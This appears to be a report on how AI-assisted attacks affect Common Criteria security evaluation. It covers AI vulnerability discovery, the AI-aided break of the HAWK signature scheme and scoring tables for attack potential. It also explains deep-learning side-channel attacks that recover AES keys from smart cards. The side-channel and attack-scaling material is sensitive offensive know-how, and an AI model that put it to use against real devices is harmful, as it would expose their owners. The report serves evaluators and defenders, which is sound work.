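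Counts like these can exaggerate what AI achieves, because models also report flaws that do not exist. The autonomous testing platform XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 vulnerability reports in the first half of 2025, and the owners of the software confirmed and resolved 130. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, shut down their reward programme for such reports in January 2026 after low-quality submissions overwhelmed them. False alarms hinder attackers less than maintainers, who have to check every report, because an attacker needs only one working exploit.

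CERT-EU also built its own system of AI agents from publicly available models. It says the system consistently finds real, exploitable vulnerabilities in applications that organisations use, and that CERT-EU reported them all to the maintainers. This shows that a capable team can build such a tool without access to restricted models, but CERT-EU gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often the tool works.

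The main consequence for products that laboratories have already evaluated is that many more flaws are becoming known in the components they share. In early November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Many network devices run on Linux. An evaluator who searched public vulnerability records for such a device in September would have missed all the flaws published in October. The certified version still contains any of those flaws that affect it, and attackers can locate each one by comparing the code before and after the patch.

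### Attacks on cryptography

A weakness in a cryptographic algorithm affects every product that relies on it, however carefully the developers wrote their software, while a flaw in a firewall's code affects only products that share that code.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The model worked for 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the news site PostQuantum.com.

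Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts that work by far more than half. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, would divide the work by 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 18 billion billion.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did not expose any product in use. But it does weaken the general assumption behind certificates that a product's cryptographic algorithms are sound. The Common Criteria do not cover the mathematical strength of these algorithms, and leave certification schemes to arrange that assessment. The laboratory checks that the product implements the algorithm correctly, while confidence in the algorithm comes largely from years of public study. HAWK had undergone some of that study. A product that used a similarly young algorithm could pass every test in its evaluation and still be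 insecure.

In November 2026, the news site Digg reported in *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) that AI agents, guided by human experts, had found both weaknesses within weeks. RSA is a signature and encryption method from the 1970s. One weakness lets attackers get around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. The findings concern RSA only with short keys, and one case is not enough to conclude that AI will break older algorithms, which researchers have attacked for decades.

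NIST stopped approving 1024-bit keys for new RSA signatures at the end of 2013, so a recently certified product should not depend on them, but older equipment might. If a device checks its software updates with a 1024-bit key fixed in its hardware, an attacker who could forge a signature could install malicious software, and the manufacturer could not replace the key remotely. Attacking one device's key may cost more than the device is worth, but bulk factoring could make the attack worthwhile by spreading the cost over thousands of keys. Neither finding shows that the longer RSA keys in current products are weak.

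In both cases, discovering the method took the most work. Once someone publishes it, other attackers may be able to use it without AI, which makes the attack's difficulty harder to score.

### How quickly attackers exploit a flaw

According to M-Trends 2026, a Google report cited by CERT-EU, the average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw has fallen from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated minus seven days. On average, then, exploitation came before the patch. Large organisations typically take 30 to 60 days to install patches, so CERT-EU concludes that the usual cycle of disclosing, patching and deploying is too slow.

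The figure is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. An average can be negative even if attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. For example, if they exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average would be minus seven days. The figure also leaves out the many flaws that nobody exploits. Most of the fall had also happened by 2023, when language models were far less capable at hacking. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), from Google's Mandiant division, put the average for that year at five days.

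Attackers were therefore getting faster before AI could have helped them much. CERT-EU notes that state-backed groups have long run large programmes to find vulnerabilities, and argues that AI lets more attackers work at that pace. The cause makes little difference to the buyer of a certified product. Patching quickly does not help against a flaw that attackers exploit before the patch exists, so the buyer also needs products that limit the damage from a break-in.

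### The attack on the European Commission

Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026) reports that the European Commission detected an attack on October 22, 2026 and confirmed it four days later. The Commission disclosed it on November 19, after press reports. It was the first cyberattack using an AI tool that the European Union had reported, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

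The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff as a whole and that he knew of no ransom demand.

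Regnier called the incident an "AI-generated" campaign and said the tool was publicly available, but he did not name it. Martin (2026) recounts in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that Politico reported CERT-EU had identified it as ARTEX, an open-source hacking platform. The FBI had warned a week earlier that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX.

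The incident shows that attackers with a free tool can disrupt a major institution. The Commission has not explained what the AI did, which products failed or how much the attackers did themselves. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the same attackers would have succeeded with conventional tools.

### New attacks, and old attacks at greater speed

The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 on organisations across several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers ran AI agents using software designed for authorised security testing. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agents' tools gave the attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacks. The agents were faster and cheaper than people and searched more thoroughly, but they were noisy and therefore easy to detect.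 The NCSC thinks standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen.

This supports the view that people often overstate AI's part in incidents, as does the record of AI models that reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of these models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, and that attacks had not risen in step with the record number of patches. Officials still saw no such rise in early November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). That is compatible with the NCSC's later warning, because attackers can use AI more often without exploiting more flaws overall.

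Incident reports can also understate AI's role. An attacker who buys a firewall and uses a model to look for flaws in its code leaves no trace of the model on the victim's network. The victim sees only the exploit, which looks the same whether a person or a model found the flaw. Investigators can most easily recognise noisy agents, and the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

The clearest examples of new attacks come from research. In its Zero Energy range, AISI saw models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier ranges. The attack on HAWK used new mathematics. Neither resembles the attacks the NCSC describes in the field. Side-channel attacks on chips that use machine learning, and attacks that use synthetic faces and voices, have their own evidence and need different tests.

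A familiar attack can do much more harm when AI makes it easier to carry out. According to a Check Point analysis cited by CERT-EU, FunkSec, a criminal group with apparently limited technical skill, briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware group using tools written largely by AI. For a firewall evaluated at AVA_VAN.1, this kind of attacker is a more immediate concern than one who invents new techniques. An AI agent can search the same public records as the evaluator and keep searching them every day after the evaluation ends.

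## How should an evaluator rate the difficulty of an attack when the attacker has AI?

Evaluators rate the difficulty of an attack by assigning points for five factors and adding up the points. The total determines whether the product fails because of a weakness or the weakness counts only as a residual vulnerability. An AI system can lower the points for several factors at once, which can change the verdict.

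### The five factors and their points

An annex to ISO/IEC 18045 sets out the calculation. The values below come from the final draft of the 2022 edition. Evaluators using the May 2026 edition should take the values from that edition's annex.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for longer |
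| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient attacker, 6 for an expert, 8 for multiple experts |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Window of opportunity | 0 if unnecessary or unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult; with none, the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for multiple bespoke |

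Elapsed time covers the whole attack, from finding the weakness to exploiting it. Expertise means general skill. A proficient attacker knows how products of this type behave, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and hardware and can devise new attacks. Evaluators reserve "multiple experts" for attacks that need experts in clearly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

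Knowledge of the product means information about its particular design. Restricted information is what the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement. Only certain teams at the developer have sensitive information, and only a few individuals have critical information.

The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many samples of the product the attack uses up. Access counts as easy if the attacker needs less than a day and fewer than ten samples, and difficult if the attacker needs at least a month or a hundred samples. Standard equipment includes free downloads and simple scripts. Specialised equipment takes some effort to get, such as power analysis tools or hundreds of PCs linked over the internet. Bespoke equipment is custom-made, tightly controlled or very expensive.

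The maximum total is 57 points, including up to 19 for elapsed time. The attacker's motivation adds no points because ISO/IEC considers it hard to turn into a probability of attack. Motivation still matters indirectly, since a determined attacker will acquire more skill and equipment.

The evaluator then compares the score of each successful attack with these bands:

| Score | Attack potential required | Claims that fail | Claims that survive |
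|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |

An attack that scores 21 requires High attack potential. To be certified at AVA_VAN.5, a product must withstand attackers with High potential, so a single successful attack with this score is enough for it to fail the vulnerability analysis.

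ISO/IEC describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and expects evaluators to adjust them for some technologies, with guidance from the certification body. Evaluators can choose an intermediate value when a factor falls near a boundary. They don't have to calculate a score for a suspected weakness when it is obvious whether the assumed attacker could carry out the attack.

### A worked example

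Suppose an attacker wants to get forbidden traffic past a firewall by exploiting an error in the code that reassembles packets. Without AI, the attack takes an expert (6) two months (7). It also requires a hardware manual that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement (3), brief access to a few units (1) and specialised equipment to read the software from a memory chip (4). The ratings in parentheses add up to 21.

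If an AI system analyses the code well enough for a proficient attacker (3) to finish within a week (1), and nothing else changes, the total falls to 12. The firewall, which failed only an AVA_VAN.5 claim at 21 points, would then also fail claims at AVA_VAN.3 and AVA_VAN.4. It would still pass at AVA_VAN.1, the level that the ND-iTC module requires.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In each row below, the points appear in the order expertise, time, knowledge, access and equipment.

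| Assumption | Points | Total | Claims that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 + 7 + 3 + 1 + 4 | 21 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| AI replaces expertise but saves no time | 3 + 7 + 3 + 1 + 4 | 18 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| AI saves time but the attacker must still be an expert | 6 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 4 | 15 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| AI does both | 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 4 | 12 | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |
| AI does both, but the attack takes a month | 3 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 4 | 15 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
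| AI does both, and a layman can use it | 0 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 4 | 9 | All |
| AI does both and makes the manual unnecessary | 3 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 | 9 | All |
| AI does both, but the attack uses up 100 units | 3 + 1 + 3 + 10 + 4 | 21 | AVA_VAN.5 |

An evaluator at AVA_VAN.1 would have to decide whether the AI system's user needs to be proficient or could be a layman, because the firewall passes only if the user must be proficient. An evaluator at AVA_VAN.3 would care more about whether the attack takes a week or a month.

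An attack whose score falls from 21 to 12 may also be missing from the evaluation report, because FMV asks for residual vulnerabilities only in the band just above the one the product must resist. In an AVA_VAN.3 evaluation, that band is Moderate, so the evaluator would not have to report an attack that scored 21. If AI later reduced the score to 12, the attack would be easy enough to fail the product, but the report might not mention it.

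### How evaluators score attacks on smart cards

Smart card evaluators use a version of the calculation that separates finding an attack from repeating it. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the details for EUCC. The scheme's expert group endorsed this version of the document in March 2025, but ENISA published it as a draft that the European Commission had yet to adopt.

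Identification covers the work of creating an attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation covers the work of repeating it on another card. Evaluators assume that a different attacker does this with step-by-step instructions from the first attacker. The table lists identification points first, then exploitation points.

| Factor | Identification / exploitation points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0/0 for under an hour, 1/3 for under a day, 2/4 for under a week, 3/6 for under a month, 5/8 for over a month, 6/10 for over four months |
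| Expertise | 0/0 for a layman, 2/2 for a proficient attacker, 5/4 for an expert, 7/6 for multiple experts |
| Knowledge of the product | 0/0 for public, 2/2 for restricted, 4/3 for sensitive, 6/5 for critical, 9/not practical for critical+ |
| Access to samples | 0/0 for under 10 samples, 1/2 for under 30, 2/4 for under 100, 3/6 for over 100 |
| Equipment | 0/0 for none, 1/2 for standard, 3/4 for specialised, 5/6 for bespoke, 7/8 for multiple bespoke |
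| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | 0 if public or unnecessary, 2 for restricted, 5 for sensitive, 9 for critical (identification only) |

Open samples are copies of the product on which the laboratory can run its own test software or switch off some protections. They make testing faster, but most attackers would struggle to get one. The "over four months" row applies only when the evaluator can justify it with measurements.

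The evaluator adds both sets of points. To pass at AVA_VAN.1 or 2, a product must have no successful attack that scores below 16. The minimum is 21 for AVA_VAN.3, 25 for AVA_VAN.4 and 31 for AVA_VAN.5. In the general method, the corresponding minimums are 10, 14, 20 and 25, so totals from the two methods are not comparable.

Suppose an attack on a smart card takes an expert (5) more than a month (5) to develop, using restricted information (2), a few samples (0) and specialised equipment (3). These factors give identification a score of 15. With the instructions, a proficient attacker (2) can repeat the attack in less than a day (3) with specialised equipment (4), so exploitation scores 9. The total is 24, which is enough for the card to pass at AVA_VAN.3.

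If AI lets a proficient attacker (2) develop the attack in less than a week (2), identification falls to 9 and the total to 18. The card now passes only at AVA_VAN.1 or 2. If AI also lets a layman repeat the attack in less than an hour, exploitation falls to 4, the total falls to 13, and the card fails at every level. The separate scores show whether AI has helped the first attacker, later attackers or both.

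Under this method, when an attack requires a new technique, evaluators award points for the effort of developing it only until a date that the certification body sets and EUCC harmonises. The rule would suit discoveries like the attack on HAWK, which others can reuse. ENISA acknowledges that the assumption of full sharing is a worst case, because rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves.

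The separate scores could be useful beyond smart cards. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes specifications for secure chips and their software, already uses the smart card method to rate attacks on software.

### What AI changes in each factor

**Expertise.** ISO/IEC defines expertise in terms of people, so an evaluator has to rate the person who uses the AI system. The 2022 text partly addresses this by noting that others may create attack tools that take little skill to use and distribute them freely. If a model does the expert's work and its user supplies only a target and a goal, the evaluator should rate the user as a layman.

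AISI's tests on simulated networks support this rating for some attacks, at least when the attacker has a model without safeguards. The attack on HAWK does not support it, because a researcher worked with the model. If an attack would otherwise need several experts, such as one in cryptography and one in hardware, a model that supplies all their knowledge could lower the expertise score from 8 to 3, or even to 0.

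ENISA's definitions are more useful here than the general ones. Under them, an expert can invent or adapt attacks, while a proficient attacker follows instructions and adjusts settings described in a manual. An evaluator could therefore check whether the model's user had to solve any problem that the model could not.

The elapsed-time score depends on calendar time, so an attacker can lower it by running many AI agents at once. Suppose a task would take one agent 60 days, and 54 days of that work could be split among agents. Sixty agents would finish in 6 + 54/60 = 6.9 days, which reduces the score from 7 to 1. The attacker still pays for 60 days of computing. Adding more agents would barely help, because they can't split the other six days of work.

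An attack that relies on an unreliable model takes longer on average than the model's best run. If each attempt takes a day and one in ten succeeds, an attacker who makes one attempt at a time needs ten days on average. Ten days scores 2 for time, while success on the first attempt would score 0. An attacker who can run all the attempts at once may still finish in a day.

The general method also cannot distinguish between attacks that take less than a day. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network and a script that finishes in a minute would both score 0. The smart card method makes finer distinctions, particularly for exploitation, where an attack scores 3 points if it takes several hours and 0 if it takes less than an hour.

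AI can help an attacker work out a product's design from the software that customers receive. If the attacker can recover everything important this way, the evaluator should score knowledge of the product as public and count the reverse engineering under time and expertise. This could lower the total score more than the loss of expertise points does, since sensitive information is worth 7 points and critical information 11.

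Reverse engineering cannot recover information that the product does not contain, and a well-protected chip may prevent anyone from copying its software. AI makes no difference to this score if the design is already public, as it is for many open-source products.

**Window of opportunity.** AI may not help with access. In one of ISO/IEC's examples, a terminal lets an attacker try at most five pass numbers every five minutes. A pass number can be as short as four digits, but the terminal rejects repeated digits and simple sequences, which leaves 7 × 8 × 9 × 10 − 14 = 5,026 four-digit numbers. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours. A language model cannot make the terminal accept guesses faster, although it might predict which numbers people prefer.

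AI can reduce the access an attacker needs if most of the work happens on a copy of the software. It can also make access harder to keep, because a defender who notices a noisy AI agent can cut it off.

**Equipment.** ISO/IEC counts extensive attack programs as specialised equipment and very sophisticated software as bespoke. If a model can write such programs in an afternoon, they could become standard equipment, which would remove 4 points for specialised equipment or 7 for bespoke. A model cannot make a microscope or a laser standard equipment. Software products could therefore lose more points under this factor than products that attackers have to open physically.

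The rating has no separate factor for computing cost. A large number of agents could reasonably count as specialised equipment, as hundreds of linked PCs do. An attack that otherwise needed only standard equipment would then gain 4 points, which would partly offset the points it lost because the agents saved time.

### Four ways to account for AI

Certification specialists were still debating these questions in autumn 2026. At the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome, the programme for the panel *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation* included AI's effect on the calculation of attack potential, along with concerns about the reliability of AI-assisted analysis and evaluators losing their skills. Another ICCC session, *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, asked whether it still makes sense to certify products in the same way.

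#### Keep the table and rescore

The simplest option is to keep the current factors and points and score the attack as an attacker with AI would carry it out. Supporters can argue that the factors already cover any tool, since compilers, search engines and automated scanners all made attackers faster without requiring a new factor. ISO/IEC also states that one factor can substitute for another, for example when software saves time, and that evaluators should consider the lower-scoring combination in the exploitation phase.

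This is a good argument about the arithmetic, because the existing factors covered everything that AI changed in the worked example. Keeping those factors also lets buyers compare new certificates with old ones.

But the table only works for attacks that the evaluator has found, so a better table would not help if an attacker's model discovers an error that the laboratory missed. Evaluators also need evidence of what a layman or proficient attacker can do with a particular model. Without agreed reference tests, one laboratory could score the firewall attack at 9 and another at 12, and only the first would fail the product at AVA_VAN.1.

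Evaluators could make these judgements more consistent by adapting the smart card method. When a laboratory uses open samples, it calculates the score both with and without them and normally takes the lower total. An evaluator could do the same for AI if the assumed attacker could get the model. The evaluation report would name the model and give both scores, the computing budget, the number of attempts and any human help. Another laboratory could then check the result or repeat the evaluation with a newer model.

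#### Count AI as equipment

An evaluator could list the AI system under equipment, as they would an oscilloscope. This would make clear which tool the evaluator assumed when scoring the attack, and it would fit ENISA's definition of equipment, which includes cloud and online services.

Counting the model as equipment is a problem because equipment can never lower the point total. If the model is standard equipment, the general method gives it 0 points and the total stays the same. If it is bespoke, the total in the worked example rises from 12 to 15, and the firewall passes at AVA_VAN.3 again. That may be fair if very few attackers can get the model, but it would be a serious mistake if anyone could rent it. The rating could also become outdated within months if an open-weight model caught up.

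ENISA classifies equipment mainly by purchase price. Equipment is standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000, and bespoke above that. A high-end graphics card counts as standard. These thresholds don't work well for AI models, because ENISA specifies that they are prices for buying equipment, not the cost of an attack, and attackers usually pay to use a model rather than buy it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardest network cost far less than €10,000, but the company that trained the model spent vastly more.

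Under ENISA's rules, an attack that uses bespoke equipment should receive at least a Moderate rating, so classifying a powerful model as bespoke could give an easy attack too high a rating. ENISA's rules also address double counting. If evaluators count complex analysis software as bespoke equipment, they must not also count the effort of writing it under time and expertise. They would need a similar rule for attack programs that a model writes.

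#### Add a factor for scale or cost

A score describes one attack, but AI may let the attacker repeat it against thousands of products. An attack that takes a week and works once is much less serious than one that takes a week to develop and then runs by itself. Adding a factor for scale would capture this difference. Cost could be another factor, since testers can measure it directly.

Either factor would require new bands. If a new factor added as many as 5 points and the bands stayed the same, some attacks would move into a higher band and more products would pass. If a new factor subtracted points for attacks that scale well, some certified products would look weaker than similar products with older certificates. Prices also change quickly, so a cost factor would need frequent updates.

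A more basic objection is that the number of possible victims affects how much harm an attack could do rather than its difficulty. A Protection Profile's author can already account for that harm when choosing an AVA_VAN level. Scoring identification and exploitation separately, as smart card evaluators do, would capture much of the benefit because it shows how easily others can repeat an attack. Other products would still need new bands, but smart card laboratories have years of experience with the method.

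#### Require a higher level of analysis

A profile could keep the table but require AVA_VAN.3 where it now requires AVA_VAN.1. The programme for ICCC's *AVA_VAN in Practice* (2026) advises developers to find out, before the evaluator does, which documents and postponed fixes such an evaluation would expose.

This option addresses weaknesses that a laboratory would otherwise miss. At AVA_VAN.1 and 2, ISO/IEC does not expect evaluators to know about attacks that appear only in conference papers and university theses. From AVA_VAN.3 upward, their search should include this research. An attacker can now use a language model to read thousands of papers, so at the lower levels ISO/IEC expects evaluators to know less than some unskilled attackers can easily find out.

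A higher level also leaves more room for error in the score. A product certified at AVA_VAN.1 may contain a known weakness that scores 10, and a one-point drop would put that weakness in the Basic band. At AVA_VAN.3, the evaluator would fail the product for any successful attack that scores below 14.

The main drawback of a higher level is that developers have to disclose more and laboratories need more time, so some products may be out of date before the evaluation ends. In the NIAP scheme, exact conformance prevents a vendor from choosing a higher level, so the profile would have to change. A higher level also doesn't include a method for rating an attacker with AI, so evaluators would still need to rescore the attacks they find.

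Every option therefore requires rescoring, and evaluators can start without waiting for a new standard. A higher level of analysis makes sense for products where an undiscovered flaw would do serious harm. The case for a new factor is weaker until laboratories have tried rescoring and found differences that the existing factors do not cover.

### Other scales for rating attacks

Other rating systems have similar problems, although most were not designed for certification. Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper by the French AI association and the cybersecurity organisation Campus Cyber, includes an indicator of how easy an attack on AI is, whether a person or an AI carries it out. The user scores time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access from 1 to 3, where 3 is easiest, then averages the scores and rounds to the nearest whole number.

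This is simpler than the Common Criteria calculation but much less precise. Suppose an expert with moderate resources and some knowledge of the system takes two months to attack a malware detector that anyone can query. The attack scores (1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 5 = 1.8, which rounds to 2, or "medium". If AI lets someone with average skills finish in a week, the average rises to 2.2, which still rounds to 2. Under the Common Criteria calculation, a similar change made the firewall in the earlier example fail two more AVA_VAN levels.

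Averaging can also hide an obstacle that would stop most attackers. An attack that requires administrator rights scores 1 for access, but if it scores 3 on everything else, the average is 2.6 and the attack counts as easy. ISO/IEC avoids the most extreme version of this problem by treating an attack as impossible when there is no window of opportunity.

Hub France IA calls its time score "particularly fragile", because an attack that took a day to prepare three years ago may take less time now. It also advises organisations to adapt the scale to their own circumstances. That is sensible for an internal risk assessment, but for certification, different laboratories need to apply the same scale in the same way.

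Another approach is to keep the five factors and redefine them for a particular technology. *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, would do this for attacks on deep learning, starting with image recognition. The rating for knowledge of the product could depend on whether the attack is black-box or white-box. Ratings for other factors could use the graphics-processor time an attack needs, the number of queries or how noticeable the altered image is.

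The proposal would also help laboratories decide which research to read. By its count, about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 have "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a common type of programming error. An evaluator could skip papers whose attacks need more effort than the claimed level covers. According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the editors may later test their scores on a model product. The proposal covers attacks on AI components, so it would not directly help rate an AI-enabled attack on an ordinary firewall. Its method could still be useful, because evaluators could define "layman with a language model" just as precisely as "black-box attack".

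General vulnerability scores are a poor substitute for a rating of attack difficulty. The best-known system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), measures how severe a vulnerability is, including the harm it could cause. The current version has an optional field for whether attackers can automate an attack, but this field does not affect the score.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems*, tested CVSS and three similar scoring systems on 56 attacks against language models, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, model extraction and poisoning. Three AI systems scored each attack, and the researchers averaged the scores and reviewed the reasoning. The scores varied very little across attacks, even though the attacks differed greatly in method and difficulty. Scoring systems with broader factors distinguished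 between the attacks somewhat better than those with fixed categories.

The low variation is a reason to doubt that these systems can rank attacks on language models, but part of it may come from averaging three answers, which tends to remove extreme values. Mansour Bahar and Wazan also checked their method on nine known software vulnerabilities. The AI systems fully matched the official CVSS ratings in seven cases, but matched those of another rating system, SSVC, in only one. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original ratings. A laboratory that wanted to use AI to calculate attack potential would need a stricter check, because in the firewall example a difference of three points decides whether the product passes at AVA_VAN.1.

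## How did chip evaluation come to include attacks by machine learning?

Chip laboratories already test against one kind of AI-enabled attack. The attacker measures a smart card's power consumption while it encrypts data, then uses a neural network to recover the secret key from the measurements. The card contains no AI. Researchers first used deep learning this way in 2016, and the EU's smart card guidance now tells evaluators to consider such attacks.

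### How power use reveals a key

A chip's transistors draw extra power when they switch between 0 and 1, so its power use depends slightly on the data it is processing. Its timing and electromagnetic radiation can also depend on the data. A side-channel attack recovers secrets from these physical effects. The lecture slides *A Deep Dive into Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* date the first academic paper on timing attacks to 1996 and the first on power attacks to 1999.

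Suppose a card encrypts data with AES, the most widely used method of encryption with a single secret key. A 128-bit key has far too many possible values to try them all, but an attacker can recover its 16 bytes one at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so this takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Early in the calculation, the card combines a key byte *k* with a known input byte *p* and looks up the result in a fixed table, *S*:

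*y* = *S*(*k* ⊕ *p*)

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two bytes bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. The attacker records the card's power use during many encryptions, and each recording is called a trace. For every possible *k*, the attacker calculates what *y* would have been in each trace and predicts the power use, typically from the number of ones in *y*. The predictions from the correct guess should match the measurements best.

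Chip designers have two main defences, hiding and masking. Hiding makes the useful signal harder to find, for example by adding random delays so that the same step happens at a different moment in each trace. Masking combines *y* with a new random value *m* each time, and the chip handles *y* ⊕ *m* and *m* separately.

Suppose masking splits a single bit *y* into two parts, and power use is proportional to the number of ones in them. If *y* is 0, the parts are equal and the total is 0 or 2. If *y* is 1, the parts differ and the total is always 1. The average is 1 in both cases, so comparing averages doesn't reveal *y*. But the spread differs, so an attacker who looks at it can still recover *y*.

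In this section, BSI means Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, not the British standards body. In *Side-Channel Resistance*, BSI accepts that an implementation may never be completely free of side channels. The aim is to make attacks impractical by forcing the attacker to collect more measurements with more expensive equipment.

### Training on one device and attacking another

In a profiled attack, the attacker first trains a model on traces from a copy of the product whose key is known. Knowing the key lets the attacker calculate the correct *y* for every trace and use it as the label. The trained model takes a trace and gives a probability for each of the 256 possible values of *y*.

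The attacker then records traces from the target, whose key is unknown, and scores each guess by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities:

score(*k*) = Σ log P(*y*<sub>i</sub> = *S*(*k* ⊕ *p*<sub>i</sub>) | trace<sub>i</sub>)

A model can identify the correct guess by combining weak evidence from many traces. If each trace makes the correct guess only 10 percent more likely relative to a wrong one, 100 traces multiply that relative likelihood by 1.1<sup>100</sup>, or almost 14,000.

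Kim, Picek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Still Making Noise* that accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, can be misleading. Evaluators instead rank all the guesses by score and note the rank of the correct one. Its average rank over repeated attacks is called guessing entropy. For one key byte, guessing entropy starts at about 128, which is no better than chance, and falls to 1 when the attack reliably succeeds. Evaluators usually measure a chip's resistance by the number of traces an attack needs to reach 1.

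### What neural networks changed

Before neural networks, the standard profiled attack was the template attack, which models the traces for each value of *y* with a normal distribution. *Strive to Fail* (Rezaeezade, 2026), a dissertation on deep learning for evaluators, describes it as the strongest profiled attack in theory. In practice, the attacker has to pick the informative moments in each trace and line the traces up, and the measurements may not follow a normal distribution.

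A neural network can learn which parts of a trace matter, even when the traces are misaligned, and needs no assumption about how the traces are distributed. It can also learn to combine the two parts of a masked value. ENISA warns that profiled attacks with machine learning can defeat chips that resist unprofiled statistical attacks, even those designed to get around masking.

Kim and colleagues revisit two experiments from 2019 that show how well this can work and how it can fail. In both, they trained networks on measurements of AES software and tried adding artificial noise to the training data. The noise discourages a network from memorising its training examples, known as overfitting.

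| Dataset | Protection | Traces for training and validation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES RD | Random delays | 20,000 and 5,000 | With added noise, about three traces were enough to recover the key |
| ASCAD, fixed key | Masking | 28,000 and 7,000 | The attack failed, but the correct key's rank kept improving as the number of traces grew |

Since the failure on ASCAD, researchers have used networks to break masked targets. Kim and colleagues report that in the most powerful attacks, the network now receives raw measurements, with no one selecting the informative parts first. In 2019 the network received only a preselected window of 700 points from each trace.

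These experiments can also exaggerate the danger, because researchers often train and attack on the same device. *Mind the Portability* (2020) criticises this practice because a real attacker usually has to train on one device and attack another, and small differences between them can ruin the model. *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* (2024) found that attacks across devices still performed worse, but that the gap was shrinking.

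Some attacks don't need a second device. Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of the cryptocurrency hardware wallet maker Ledger, used deep learning to break the reference implementation of ML-KEM, a key agreement method designed to resist quantum computers. *Non-Profiled Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks on ML-KEM* explains that the attacker needed only the victim's device and the ability to send it chosen messages. A reference implementation is a much easier target than a hardened chip, but the result means evaluators cannot dismiss machine learning just because attackers have no second device to train on.

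BSI's *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cryptography* concludes that machine learning generally works best when combined with expert knowledge of where a chip is likely to leak. In 2018, a BSI team won two parts of an international competition by recovering an AES key with a neural network and a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The team adapted the network for the 2020 competition, where the target was a cipher with special protection against side-channel attacks, and won all the prizes awarded.

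### The German guide and AIS 46

BSI publishes numbered notes, known by the German abbreviation AIS, on how evaluators should apply the Common Criteria. AIS 46 covers cryptographic algorithms and random number generators. It already had guides with minimum requirements for side-channel analysis of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. When BSI last revised them, it added a foundational document on best practice and the *Guidelines for Evaluating Machine-Learning based Side-Channel Attack Resistance*. The new guidelines date from February 2024, according to *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025).

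Most research had used machine learning to attack encryption with a single secret key, and BSI found few or no results for public-key and quantum-resistant methods. It started a project to find out which techniques carry over to these methods, and whether they beat classical statistical methods or work best alongside them. The guide came out of this project, and BSI intends it to serve as a basis for evaluations "in the future".

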